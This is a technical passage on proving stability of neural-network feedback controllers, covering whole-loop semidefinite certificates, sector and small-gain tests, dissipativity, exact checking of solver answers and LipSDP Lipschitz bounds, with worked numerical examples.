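In Loop A, both neurons can use the sector [0, 1], which holds for every input. The state then doesn't have to stay inside a region, so the containment condition is unnecessary and a solution of the decrease condition proves global stability.

Take P = 1 and the multipliers 0.8 and 1.4. These numbers follow the scaling of Yin and colleagues, whose constraint matrix counts every sector inequality twice. The weights on the inequalities as written here are therefore 1.6 and 2.8:

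(0.5x − 1.2w₂)² − x² + 1.6w₁(x − w₁) + 2.8w₂(w₁ − w₂)

Expanding this expression gives the quadratic form of the following matrix:

| | x | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.75 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| w₁ | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| w₂ | −0.6 | 1.4 | −1.36 |

A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when its leading minors, the determinants of the top-left 1×1, 2×2 and larger blocks, are all positive. After reversing every sign in the table, the minors are

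- 0.75
- 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.8² = 0.56
- 0.162 − 0.1984 + 0.096 = 0.0596

All three are positive, so the matrix in the table is negative definite and Loop A converges from every starting state. The factor of two is easy to lose when copying multipliers between programs. Without it, weights of 0.8 and 1.4 would make the last diagonal entry 1.44 − 1.4 = +0.04, and the certificate would fail.

The same matrix also gives a convergence rate. Its top-left entry can rise by 0.0596/0.216 ≈ 0.276 before the matrix loses definiteness, where 0.216 is the determinant of the lower-right 2×2 block with reversed signs. So V falls by at least 27.5 percent at each step, and |x⁺| ≤ 0.852|x|. The slope calculation in the first section gave a better factor of 0.7, so the certified rate is valid but somewhat conservative. A user can certify a particular rate by requiring V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) for a fixed ρ below 1, as Hashemi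 and colleagues do. This changes one term of the matrix.

### What a global certificate requires of the plant

The proof for Loop A depends on the plant being stable without a controller. The sector [0, 1] permits w = 0 for any input, so the decrease condition must also hold for z = (x, 0, …, 0). For these z, the condition reduces to AᵀPA − P ≺ 0, the Lyapunov inequality for the plant alone. If A has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more, no P satisfies this inequality, and a solver reports infeasibility however well the network controls the plant.

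La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this limit in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*. They model the plant as a recurrent network with sigmoid activations and control it with linear feedback u = Kx. Their global matrix inequality has a solution only if two linear loops are stable and share a quadratic Lyapunov function. One loop has all sigmoid outputs set to zero, and the other has every sigmoid replaced by the identity. For Loop A, the corresponding linear loops are x⁺ = 0.5x and x⁺ = −0.7x, which share the Lyapunov function x².

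One remedy is a linear term beside the network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write the controller as u = Ky + Vη, where y is the measurement and η collects the neuron outputs. With full state measurement, setting η = 0 leaves A + BK in place of A, so the linear term can do the basic stabilizing and the network can improve on it. Adding −0.5x to Loop B's controller gives x⁺ = 0.7x − tanh x. With P = 1 and a weight of 1.4 on the global sector inequality,

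(0.7x − w)² − x² + 1.4w(x − w) = −0.51x² − 0.4w²

and the modified loop is globally stable.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, use this structure for a spacecraft docking with another. Without control, the spacecraft's drift does not die out, and the model has no eigenvalue inside the unit circle. They design a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear feedback that minimizes a quadratic cost, and then train a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add a correction. Their whole-loop program gives an upper bound of 1.15 on the gain from thrust disturbances to differences in the state.

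Another option is to use an activation that outputs zero only when its input is zero. Calafiore and El Ghaoui certify a controller with no linear term for x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the same unstable plant as in Loop B. Its two neurons use the leaky ReLU max(r, 0.5r), which lies in the sector [0.5, 1]. This sector excludes zero output at a nonzero input, so the proof no longer has to cover the uncontrolled plant.

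Both remedies let the command grow without limit as the state grows. Real actuators have limited output, and a bounded controller cannot stabilize an unstable plant globally, as the first section noted. With |u| ≤ 1 in x⁺ = 1.2x + u, no controller can bring the state back from above 5, because the next state is at least 1.2x − 1, which is greater than x. Loop B's region of attraction, |x| < 4.9995, is almost as large as any controller with this limit could achieve. If the linear term −0.5x had to pass through the same actuator, the modified loop would not be globally stable.

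Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore restrict their global inequalities to unconstrained inputs and ask for a separate regional check when an unstable plant has a hard input limit. They do this check by hand for x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1. The controller sets u to −1.5x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. If |x| ≤ 2/3, the next state is zero. If |x| is between 2/3 and 1, the next state has magnitude 1.5|x| − 1, which is at most 1/2, so the state after that is zero.

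### The inverted pendulum

The inverted pendulum of Yin and colleagues combines an unstable plant, a limited motor and a trained network. The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.5 Nms/rad, and its state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity. The motor can supply at most 0.7 Nm. Gravity exerts a torque of about 0.74 sin θ Nm, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum at rest more than about 72 degrees from upright. Near upright, the angle of the uncontrolled pendulum grows by about 2.7 percent per 0.02-second time step. The global sector [0, 1] therefore cannot produce a certificate.

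The controller has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons each. Yin and colleagues trained it with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward. During training they sampled the torque at random around the network's output, but they removed this randomness for the analysis. They also fixed all biases at zero, so that the upright position is an equilibrium and the sectors can pass through the origin.

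The pendulum is nonlinear because gravity acts through sin θ. Yin and colleagues write sin θ as θ minus a remainder, keep θ in the linear model, and bound the remainder θ − sin θ with separate quadratic constraints. This requires the version of their theorem for uncertain plants, whose proof has the same structure. For |θ| ≤ 0.73 rad, about 42 degrees, the remainder is between 0 and 0.087 times θ, and its slope is between 0 and 0.2548. They also use a local sector to bound the effect of the torque limit. If interval arithmetic shows that the network's command never exceeds some ū ≥ 0.7, the clipped command is between 0.7/ū and 1 times the original.

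The assumptions to verify are thus that |θ| ≤ 0.73 and that the input to each of the 32 first-layer neurons has magnitude at most 0.1. The containment conditions enforce both. Solving the program with the commercial solver MOSEK gave an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity that lies inside both bounds. Yin and colleagues plot the ellipse over simulated trajectories but don't print P or the lengths of the axes. The experiment shows that the method works on a trained network of this size, but not how much of the true region of attraction it recovers.

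### Choosing the activation interval

In Loop B, the widest interval that still gives a certificate is also the best one, but with several state variables and many neurons, a narrower one may be better. The ellipsoid must fit between the planes where the first-layer inputs reach their limits. If a neuron in the pendulum network had a weight of 0.5 on the angle, the limit of 0.1 would exclude every resting position beyond 0.2 rad. A wider interval moves these planes outwards, but the solver must then find one V that decreases for every network in a larger family, so it may find only a thin ellipsoid, or none.

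The grid search that Yin and colleagues suggest uses one number, δ, as the half-width for all first-layer neurons. In their second example, a car-steering model with four state variables, an actuator limit and some actuator uncertainty, the program was feasible up to δ = 0.67 with local sectors alone and up to 1.4 with the off-by-one constraint added. At δ = 0.6, the extra constraint reduced the trace from 4.4 to 2.9 and raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the certified set grew by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3.4.

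For some activation functions, the solver can choose the region itself. La Bella and colleagues start from a known inequality for the saturation sat(y), which clips y to the range from −1 to 1:

(y − sat(y))(sat(y) + hx) ≥ 0 whenever |hx| ≤ 1

If |y| ≤ 1, the first factor is zero. If y > 1, the first factor is positive and the second, 1 + hx, is nonnegative. The case y < −1 is symmetric. The row vector h is free, so after a change of variables the program can optimize it together with P, which fits the region |hx| ≤ 1 to the loop. The test no longer requires the plant with its linear feedback to be stable. The inequality can fail for other sigmoids, so La Bella and colleagues write a sigmoid as the saturation minus a correction that lies in a sector [0, θ]. For tanh, θ is 1 − tanh 1 ≈ 0.238.

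The certified set is still an ellipsoid, so it may miss much of a region of attraction that has another shape. Sum-of-squares methods, such as the one in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022), allow polynomial Lyapunov functions but require more computation.

### How the cost grows with the network

The matrix in the decrease condition has one row for each state variable and one for each neuron. For a linear plant with two state variables and a network like the pendulum's, this matrix is 66 × 66. The unknowns are the three entries of P and 64 multipliers. The 32 containment matrices are 3 × 3. A modern solver handles a program of this size easily.

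The neurons soon account for most of the computation. For m unknowns and an n × n matrix, a general interior-point solver needs on the order of mn³ + m²n² + m³ operations per iteration if it ignores the structure of the matrices. Both m and n grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so the work grows with the fourth power of that number, and doubling the network multiplies it by about 16. In the docking example, Wang and colleagues also apply tanh to the two outputs, which makes 514 neurons. With the state, the uncertainty and the disturbance signals, the matrix is 522 × 522. By the same estimate, each iteration takes roughly 4,000 times as much work as for the 66 × 66 matrix. Memory use grows too, and Wang and colleagues name computation and memory as the main limitation of whole-loop programs for deep and wide networks.

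The off-by-one constraint makes the growth steeper. Its filter states give P alone about n²/2 unknowns, so the m³ term grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons. For large networks, better constraints make it harder to fit the program on the computer.

Most entries of the large matrix are zero because the constraints for each layer involve only that layer and the one before it, and the plant connects only the state with the last hidden layer. A solver that exploits this pattern needs much less computation than estimated above.

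### Checking the solver's answer

A solver's report that a problem is "solved" does not prove that the theorem's inequalities hold exactly, because solvers compute with rounded numbers and stop when the remaining error is below a tolerance. According to *Computation of minimal periods for ordinary differential equations* (2025), numerical solutions of semidefinite programs usually violate the equality constraints slightly. Matrices that should be positive semidefinite can also have slightly negative eigenvalues, most often near the optimal value, because the best solution normally lies on the boundary of the permitted set. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) reports the same behaviour in a geometry problem, with smallest eigenvalues very close to zero.

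The first precaution is to leave a margin in the inequalities. Solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so Yin and colleagues replace "≺ 0" in the decrease condition with "⪯ −εI", where I is the identity matrix and ε = 10⁻⁶. This margin is useful only if it exceeds the solver's error. The containment condition also needs a margin, because minimizing the trace expands the ellipsoid until it touches at least one of the limits. Multiplying P and all the multipliers by 1.001 after the solve provides one. The decrease condition still holds after this scaling, and the ellipsoid's axes shrink by only 0.05 percent.

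Next, a separate program takes only P and the multipliers from the solver and rebuilds the matrices using A, B and the network weights. The solver's residuals on its internal equality constraints then no longer matter, because the rebuilt matrices satisfy those equations by construction. The remaining checks are that P is positive definite, the multipliers are nonnegative, and the eigenvalues of the rebuilt matrices have the right signs.

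Calafiore and El Ghaoui did this for their leaky-ReLU controller, using a version of the inequality that also bounds a running cost. They rounded P to 1.3006 and the common multiplier to 0.7749, rebuilt the 3 × 3 matrix and found a largest eigenvalue of −2.23 × 10⁻⁵. Recomputing it by hand from the printed weights gives the same value. The margin is small because they were looking for the smallest P that works. Rounding P further to 1.30, with the same multiplier, raises the largest eigenvalue to about +0.0003, and the certificate no longer holds. The eigenvalues must therefore be computed from the rounded numbers that the user will store and publish, not from the solver's original output.

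Loop A has a much larger margin. The largest eigenvalue of its matrix is about −0.047, so the matrix would stay negative definite even if every entry were off by up to 0.015.

Computing eigenvalues numerically also introduces rounding errors, so for a proof, the last step has to use exact arithmetic or account for every rounding error. Weights stored as floating-point numbers are already exact fractions, and P and the multipliers can be rounded to fractions. Sector limits of tanh usually cannot be written exactly, so they must be rounded outwards. In the pendulum example, the slope limit of θ − sin θ at 0.73 rad is 0.25483, so an exact proof should use 0.2549 instead of the printed 0.2548.

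If a matrix has exact entries, determinants can show whether it is semidefinite or definite using only addition and multiplication. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks semidefinite matrices this way. Semidefiniteness requires every principal minor to be nonnegative, including those that skip rows, and a 66 × 66 matrix has about 7 × 10¹⁹ of them. Requiring a strict margin reduces the check to whether the 66 leading minors are positive, which is another reason to insist on one.

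*A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) uses a different exact test, which also works by hand for Loop A. Reverse the signs in Loop A's matrix and multiply by 100 to get an integer matrix M. An ordinary floating-point calculation then suggests a lower triangular integer matrix T that makes TMTᵀ nearly diagonal. For Loop A, the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 4) work:

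| M | | | TMTᵀ | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | −80 | 60 | 75 | −5 | −5 |
| −80 | 160 | −140 | −5 | 75 | −5 |
| 60 | −140 | 136 | −5 | −5 | 171 |

In each row on the right, the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries, so TMTᵀ is positive definite. T is invertible because its diagonal has no zeros, so M is positive definite too. The floating-point calculation does not have to be guaranteed accurate, because a badly chosen T makes the integer test fail and cannot make a false claim pass.

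For larger matrices, interval arithmetic is often more practical than exact fractions, which can grow to thousands of digits. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) replaces each entry with a small interval containing the true value, then computes a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a positive definite matrix into triangular parts. If the resulting diagonal intervals are all positive, the matrix is positive definite. The method can recognize only matrices that are positive definite by a sufficient margin, so users must leave some slack, for example by slightly enlarging an ellipsoid. *Simulating the quantum switch with quantum circuits is computationally hard* (2024) describes faster floating-point tests with rigorous bounds on all rounding errors.

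Verifying the solver's code would not remove the need for these checks. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) develops a solver with machine-checked proofs about its code, but floating-point arithmetic still introduces numerical error into the test for positive definiteness. Checking one answer is much easier than proving a solver correct for all inputs, and it works equally well for answers from unverified solvers.

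## Treating the network as one block with a bounded gain or supply rate

A whole-loop certificate uses at least one inequality for every neuron. The second approach uses a single inequality relating the whole network's input to its output, and proves stability from that inequality and the plant. The matrix in that proof has one row per state variable and one per network output, regardless of the number of neurons.

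### One inequality for the network and a matching one for the plant

Let the network read the state x and return w, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bw. For Loop A we put the output weight into the plant, which gives w = tanh(tanh x), A = 0.5 and B = −1.2. The inequality has the form of a quadratic supply rate, which Simpson-Porco (2017), in *Equilibrium-Independent Dissipativity with Quadratic Supply Rates*, describes with three matrices Q, S and R:

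s(x, w) = wᵀQw + 2wᵀSx + xᵀRx

A dissipative block has a storage function that never grows faster than the supply rate s. A feedforward network has no state, so we can set its storage function to zero. Dissipativity then means that s(x, w) ≥ 0 for every input x.

The plant has to match this inequality. We look for P ≻ 0 and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 with

[AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB; BᵀPA, BᵀPB] + λ[R, Sᵀ; S, Q] ≺ 0

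Multiplying by (x, w) on both sides gives V(x⁺) − V(x) + λs(x, w) < 0 for V(x) = xᵀPx. Since s ≥ 0 for the network, V falls at every step. The condition also implies that the plant is dissipative with supply rate −λs, so the two supply rates cancel when we add them.

Familiar properties of a block correspond to particular choices of the three matrices. For one input and one output they are:

| Property | Q | S | R | Inequality |
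|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at most γ | −1 | 0 | γ² | w² ≤ γ²x² |
| Passivity | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | wx ≥ 0 |
| Sector [α, β] | −1 | (α + β)/2 | −αβ | (w − αx)(βx − w) ≥ 0 |
| Sector [0, 1] | −1 | 1/2 | 0 | w(x − w) ≥ 0 |

A gain bound is thus the sector [−γ, γ]. Passivity only requires the output to have the same sign as the input.

The passivity test works well in continuous time. Take the plant dx/dt = −0.5x − 1.2w and V = x²/2. Then dV/dt = −0.5x² − 1.2xw, which is at most −0.5x² whenever wx ≥ 0. The same proof works with any positive number in place of 1.2. In discrete time, however, the state can overshoot zero. For example, the passive network w = 2x turns Loop A's plant into x⁺ = −1.9x, which diverges. The matrix condition cannot be met using passivity alone for any plant of the form x⁺ = Ax + Bw with B ≠ 0, because with Q = 0 its lower-right block is BᵀPB, which is never negative definite.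 A sampled loop therefore needs a limit on the size of the network's output as well as its sign, and the sector [0, 1] provides both.

### Loop A fails the small-gain test and passes the sector test

A Lipschitz bound ℓ limits how much the network's output changes per unit change of input. If the network maps 0 to 0, comparing any input x with 0 gives ‖w‖ ≤ ℓ‖x‖. With L = ℓ², this becomes ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²/L ≥ 0, a supply rate with R = I, S = 0 and Q = −I/L. We can set λ = 1, because dividing the whole condition by λ only rescales P. The result is the small-gain LMI that Wang and colleagues use as their scalable baseline:

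[AᵀPA − P + I, AᵀPB; BᵀPA, BᵀPB − I/L] ≺ 0

The slope of tanh(tanh x) never exceeds 1, so L = 1 for Loop A and the matrix is

[1 − 0.75P, −0.6P; −0.6P, 1.44P − 1]

Both diagonal entries must be negative. The first requires P > 4/3 and the second P < 0.694, so no P works. The bound |w| ≤ |x| is too loose to certify stability, because it also admits w = −x, which gives the unstable loop x⁺ = 1.7x.

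The sector [0, 1] excludes that case. With P = 1 and a multiplier of 0.9, in the convention that counts each sector inequality twice, the weight on w(x − w) is 1.8 and

(0.5x − 1.2w)² − x² + 1.8w(x − w) = −0.75x² + 0.6xw − 0.36w²

This is negative except at (0, 0), since 4 × 0.75 × 0.36 = 1.08 exceeds 0.6² = 0.36, so the loop is globally stable. The expression would stay nonpositive if the coefficient of x² rose by 0.5, so V at least halves at each step and |x⁺| ≤ 0.71|x|, close to the true factor of 0.7.

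The cross term wx is positive when the output has the same sign as the input, and the plant's factor of −1.2 then pushes the state back towards zero. A gain bound omits this term and compares only w² with x², so it allows both feedback that corrects the state and feedback that drives it away from zero.

We can also recover the sign by moving a known linear part of the network into the plant. A sector [α, β] is the same as the bound |w − cx| ≤ r|x| with centre c = (α + β)/2 and radius r = (β − α)/2. For Loop A, c = r = 0.5, so w = 0.5x + ε with |ε| ≤ 0.5|x|. Substituting this into the loop gives x⁺ = −0.1x − 1.2ε. The gain bound on ε then gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.7|x|, which proves stability, whereas the gain bound on the whole network did not.

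This shift is necessary when the plant is unstable. The top-left block of the small-gain LMI requires AᵀPA − P + I ≺ 0, which has a solution only if the plant is stable without the network. So no gain bound on the network, however small, can prove that Loop B is stable. But on the interval [−2, 2], tanh x = 0.74x + ε with |ε| ≤ 0.26|x|. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.46x − ε, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.72|x|. Because this bound is local, the proof must also show that the state stays in the interval, as in a whole-loop certificate.

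The loop x⁺ = 0.5x − b tanh(tanh x), where b is the network's output weight, is globally stable for b between 0 and 1.5, and its equilibrium is unstable for b above 1.5. The sector test proves stability for every b below 1.5, but the small-gain test does so only below 0.5. If we reverse the sign of the feedback, the true limit is 0.5. The small-gain test ignores this sign, so its limit is exact for the reversed loop but too strict for the original.

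### Proving the network's inequality

In Loop A, a short argument proves the sector. tanh keeps the sign of its input and never increases its magnitude, so two of them in a row give a value between 0 and x. A network with many inputs and weights of mixed sign needs a computation. Hashemi and colleagues choose the supply rate first and then look for multipliers on the layers' own inequalities such that their weighted sum never exceeds the chosen supply rate. The sum is nonnegative, so the supply rate is too. Their matrix inequality contains every neuron but not the plant, and a Lipschitz bound is one special case. (The next section covers cheaper ways to compute such bounds.)

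Their method can miss inequalities that the network satisfies. Suppose we know only that each neuron in Loop A lies in the sector [0, 1]. No nonnegative combination λ₁w₁(x − w₁) + λ₂w₂(w₁ − w₂) stays below w₂(x − w₂) for all values of the three variables. The chosen supply rate has no x² term to outweigh the product λ₁w₁x, which forces λ₁ = 0, and then nothing matches the product w₂x. Adding x²/4 to the supply rate makes the proof possible:

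w₂(x − w₂) + x²/4 = w₁(x − w₁) + 2w₂(w₁ − w₂) + (w₁ − w₂ − x/2)²

Every term on the right is nonnegative. This weaker supply rate allows w/x to range from −0.21 to 1.21. Loop A still passes with P = 1 and the weight 1.8, since the total becomes −0.3x² + 0.6xw − 0.36w². But the largest output weight the test can certify falls from 1.5 to 1.24.

The whole-loop program uses the same two sectors and certifies stability for every b below 1.5. For b = 1.4, one valid certificate is P = 1 with weights of 2.6 and 2.8 on the two sector inequalities. The program covers this range because it chooses the weights together with the plant's P, whereas the block test fixes their ratio at 1 to 2 before the plant is included. A later section shows how coupling matrices restore some of this freedom.

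### Controllers with memory

A recurrent controller has a state of its own, and its output depends on past inputs. A step-by-step inequality between input and output then generally fails. Consider a controller with one state ξ:

ξ⁺ = 0.5ξ + 0.5 tanh x, w = ξ

If x = 0 and ξ = 1, the output is 1 although the input is zero, which violates w² ≤ γ²x² for every γ. The controller nevertheless has a gain of at most 1 over time. With the storage function 2ξ² and t = tanh x,

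2(ξ⁺)² − 2ξ² = t² − ξ² − ½(t − ξ)² ≤ x² − w²

When the output x is larger in magnitude than the input w, the storage function falls by at least x² − w², so the total excess of x² over w² can never be larger than the initial storage.

The sum of the plant's and controller's storage functions is then a Lyapunov function for the combined closed-loop state. *Youla-REN* (2021) uses this step for recurrent controllers that augment an existing controller. Adding the two dissipation inequalities cancels the terms for the signals that the parts exchange and leaves one inequality for the closed loop. The recurrent networks in this line of work have a quadratic storage function, written ΔxᵀPΔx in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021), where Δx is the difference between two trajectories of the network's state.

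### Closed-loop dissipativity as a specification

Besides describing the network, a supply rate can specify how the closed loop must respond to outside signals. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) requires the closed loop to satisfy a supply rate s(d, e) between an outside disturbance d and a performance output e, such as the state's deviation from its target.

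Their plant is a linear continuous-time system connected to an uncertain block. The block can hold nonlinearities, uncertain parameters or unmodelled dynamics, provided that it satisfies a known IQC. The controller has the same form, with activation functions in place of the uncertain block and, if desired, a state of its own. A feedforward network is the special case without a state. Connecting the two gives one linear system with state x = (x_p, x_k), the plant's and the controller's states together, and one block that collects everything nonlinear or uncertain. Let v and w be that block's input and output, and let q(v, w) be the quadratic form of its constraint. The closed loop is dissipative if some P ⪰ 0 and λ ≥ 0 satisfy

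2xᵀP(Ax + B_w w + B_d d) + λq(v, w) − s(d, e) ≤ 0 for all x, w and d

where A, B_w and B_d now belong to the closed loop. The first term is the time derivative of xᵀPx. Integrating from 0 to T removes the constraint term, whose integral is nonnegative, and leaves the dissipation inequality for the loop. If the IQC involves filters, Junnarkar and colleagues first add the filter states to x.

The supply rate s determines which property the inequality proves. With s = 0 and P ≻ 0, the loop is stable, but because the inequality is not strict, it shows only that the storage function never grows. Proving convergence requires an extra margin. With s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖², the loop has a gain of at most γ from disturbance to error. With s = dᵀe, the loop is passive, which helps if it is later connected to another passive system. Dissipativity is therefore more general than stability, and one matrix inequality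 covers all three cases. The inequality includes every neuron, so its size is comparable to that of the whole-loop certificates. P can also include cross terms between plant and controller states, which a sum of two separate storage functions cannot.

In their second example, a cart carries a flexible metal rod, and the certificate uses a simpler model in which the rod is rigid. An uncertain block with gain at most 0.1 covers the difference between the two. The specification limits the gain from a disturbance force to the rigid model's position and velocity. Junnarkar and colleagues give the limit as 0.99, but the supply rate they print is proportional to 0.99d² − ‖e‖², so γ² is 0.99 and the certified gain is about 0.995.

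Their pendulum example guarantees stability, with s = 0. It places sin θ in the sector [0, 1], which is correct only within half a turn of upright. The matrix condition does not ensure that motions stay in that range, so the guarantee covers only those that do. They designed the controllers in continuous time but ran them in discrete steps, and they note that this voids the guarantee in simulation. They also use the condition to constrain training, which a later section covers.

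### Biases and the incremental version

Biases usually make a network violate the inequalities in the table above. An incremental supply rate avoids this problem by applying to differences. For any two inputs x and x′ with outputs w and w′, it requires s(x − x′, w − w′) ≥ 0. The network has the same biases for both inputs, so they cancel when we subtract one set of network equations from the other. For example, *R2DN* (2025) describes recurrent networks with bias terms in the state, the activation inputs and the output, and all three disappear from the equations for the differences.

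For a linear plant, the matching condition doesn't change, since Δx⁺ = AΔx + BΔw has the same A and B. Only the network's inequality has to be stronger. In Loop A, the slope of tanh(tanh x) lies in [0, 1], so Δw(Δx − Δw) ≥ 0. With the earlier numbers, this proves that each step multiplies the distance between any two trajectories by at most 0.71. Adding a bias of 1 to the first neuron moves the equilibrium from 0 to about −0.69 but doesn't change the certificate.

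*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) gives the corresponding definition for a recurrent network. The network is contracting if two copies with the same input and different starting states approach each other at least as fast as τα^k, for some τ > 0 and some α between 0 and 1.

Simpson-Porco studies equilibrium-independent dissipativity, a requirement between classical and incremental dissipativity. It compares any trajectory with any equilibrium that a constant input can produce, but not with every other trajectory. For a nonlinear plant, this can hold where the incremental property fails, though it may need a different storage function for each equilibrium. In his example of a damped mass on a nonlinear spring, subtracting a constant from the energy does not give a valid storage function for the shifted equilibrium.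 For a static network, every input-output pair is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium-independent and incremental properties coincide.

Incremental convergence does not guarantee an equilibrium when part of the loop varies with time. Wang and colleagues construct the loop x⁺ = (0.5 + β)x + b, where b is a bias and β alternates between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two trajectories converge to each other, but for b = 1 they end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. In any incrementally convergent loop, if one trajectory converges to a point, all others converge to the same point. A loop whose equations do not change with time always has such a point if every step shrinks distances by a fixed factor.

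### Comparison with the whole-loop program

For the spacecraft docking controller, the whole-loop matrix is 522 × 522 and the small-gain matrix is 10 × 10. The small-gain matrix has four rows for the state and two each for the actuator uncertainty, the disturbance and the network's outputs, but none for the 512 hidden neurons. The network's Lipschitz bound still has to be computed, but that computation doesn't involve the plant.

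Wang and colleagues compared the bounds that each method can certify on the closed loop's incremental gain, where a smaller bound is better. They tested the docking controller and two synthetic loops whose networks had 50 neurons per layer.

| Closed loop | Whole-loop program | Small gain, tightest Lipschitz bound | Small gain, loosest Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 1.15 | 1.79 | 2.10 |
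| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 7.40 | 10.75 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 9.82 | 11.60 |

The loss from the first column to the second comes from reducing the network to one number, and the further loss in the third comes from using looser estimates of that number that take less computation. In exchange, the small-gain test can handle deep networks. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the whole-loop program ran out of memory at 80 layers, while the small-gain test with a fast Lipschitz estimate still certified a gain of 7.61 for the one-state plant with a 5,000-layer network.

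The block route also makes it easier to reuse work when the plant changes, because the network's inequality doesn't contain A or B. Only the small matching condition has to be solved again. In Loop A, the sector [0, 1] certifies every plant x⁺ = ax − 1.2w with a between 0.2 and 1, each with its own multiplier. A whole-loop program would have to be solved again, with every neuron included, for each new value of a. If the network's inequality holds only locally, the user must also check that the new loop stays in the region where it holds.

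Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, summarize the plant instead of the controller. They train neural networks to represent a storage function V for the plant and a supply rate xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu, where Q, S and R may depend on the state and R is positive definite. The controller follows directly from the supply rate as u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx. Substituting it gives

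dV/dt ≤ −xᵀ(SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q)x

so the loop is stable if the matrix in brackets is positive definite. A solver that searches the whole region for counterexamples checks these conditions, and training continues on any that it finds. The same controller stabilizes every other plant that satisfies the dissipation inequality with this supply rate, even if the new plant needs a different storage function. Someone still has to find that function and verify the inequality for the new plant.

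## Certifying the network layer by layer

The small-gain test needs a Lipschitz bound for the network, and a loose bound can make the test fail for a stable loop. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so practical methods compute an upper bound, which they can do using matrices about the size of one layer.

The network has l − 1 hidden layers with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₗ₋₁, followed by a linear output layer with weight matrix Wₗ. All activation functions have slopes in [0, 1]. The biases cancel, as in any incremental bound.

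### The product of the layer norms

The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most that W can lengthen a vector. An activation function with slope in [0, 1] never enlarges a difference between two inputs. Multiplying the norms therefore gives a valid bound:

L ≤ ‖Wₗ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖

This takes a fraction of a second even for deep networks, but the result is often loose because each matrix reaches its norm only in certain directions. Take W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 2), with two tanh neurons between them. The network's outputs are tanh(2x₁) and 2 tanh(x₂), so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The product of the norms is 4, twice the true value, because W₁ doubles only the first coordinate and W₂ only the second.

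The looseness also matters for training, because limiting every layer separately can exclude networks that meet the overall limit. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returns to the small cosine-like network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5. Its slope never exceeds 1, but both of its weight matrices have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. A network of the same size whose layers each had norm 1 fitted the cosine clearly worse.

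### LipSDP's matrix

LipSDP, the semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues, treats all layers together. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs to the network, and Δw⁽ⁱ⁾ the resulting difference in the outputs of hidden layer i. For a network with two hidden layers, the program uses this matrix:

| | Δx | Δw⁽¹⁾ | Δw⁽²⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx | I | −½W₁ᵀΛ₁ | 0 |
| Δw⁽¹⁾ | −½Λ₁W₁ | Λ₁ | −½W₂ᵀΛ₂ |
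| Δw⁽²⁾ | 0 | −½Λ₂W₂ | Λ₂ − F W₃ᵀW₃ |

Each Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative multiplier per neuron, and F is a number. The solver maximizes F while keeping the matrix positive semidefinite, and the Lipschitz bound is then 1/√F.

To see why, multiply the matrix on both sides by (Δx, Δw⁽¹⁾, Δw⁽²⁾). The result is

‖Δx‖² − (weighted sum of slope terms) − F‖Δy‖² ≥ 0

where Δy is the difference in the network's output and the slope terms are the products Δw(Δv − Δw), one per neuron. These products are never negative, so removing them leaves F‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖².

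For Loop A's network, tanh(tanh x), all weights are 1. With both multipliers equal to 2 and F = 1, the matrix gives

(Δx − Δw₁)² + (Δw₁ − Δw₂)²

which is never negative, so L ≤ 1. The certificate holds for all inputs, but it concerns the network alone and, like any gain bound, ignores the sign of the output.

LipSDP has two valid versions. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier, and LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all neurons in a layer, which is faster but looser. (A third version, with multipliers for pairs of neurons, relies on the invalid constraint described earlier.)

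Neither version can give a bound below ‖Wₗ · … · W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, because the slope constraints allow every activation function to be the identity, which reduces the network to that product. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant and judge the tightness of their results by it, but the norm can exceed the true constant when the network has biases. For tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1), the product of the matrices is 2, but the slope never exceeds 1.08 because the two neurons are never steep at the same input. A LipSDP bound close to this norm is therefore close to the smallest bound LipSDP can give, but it may still be well above the true constant. Sampling pairs of inputs does give a lower bound on the true constant.

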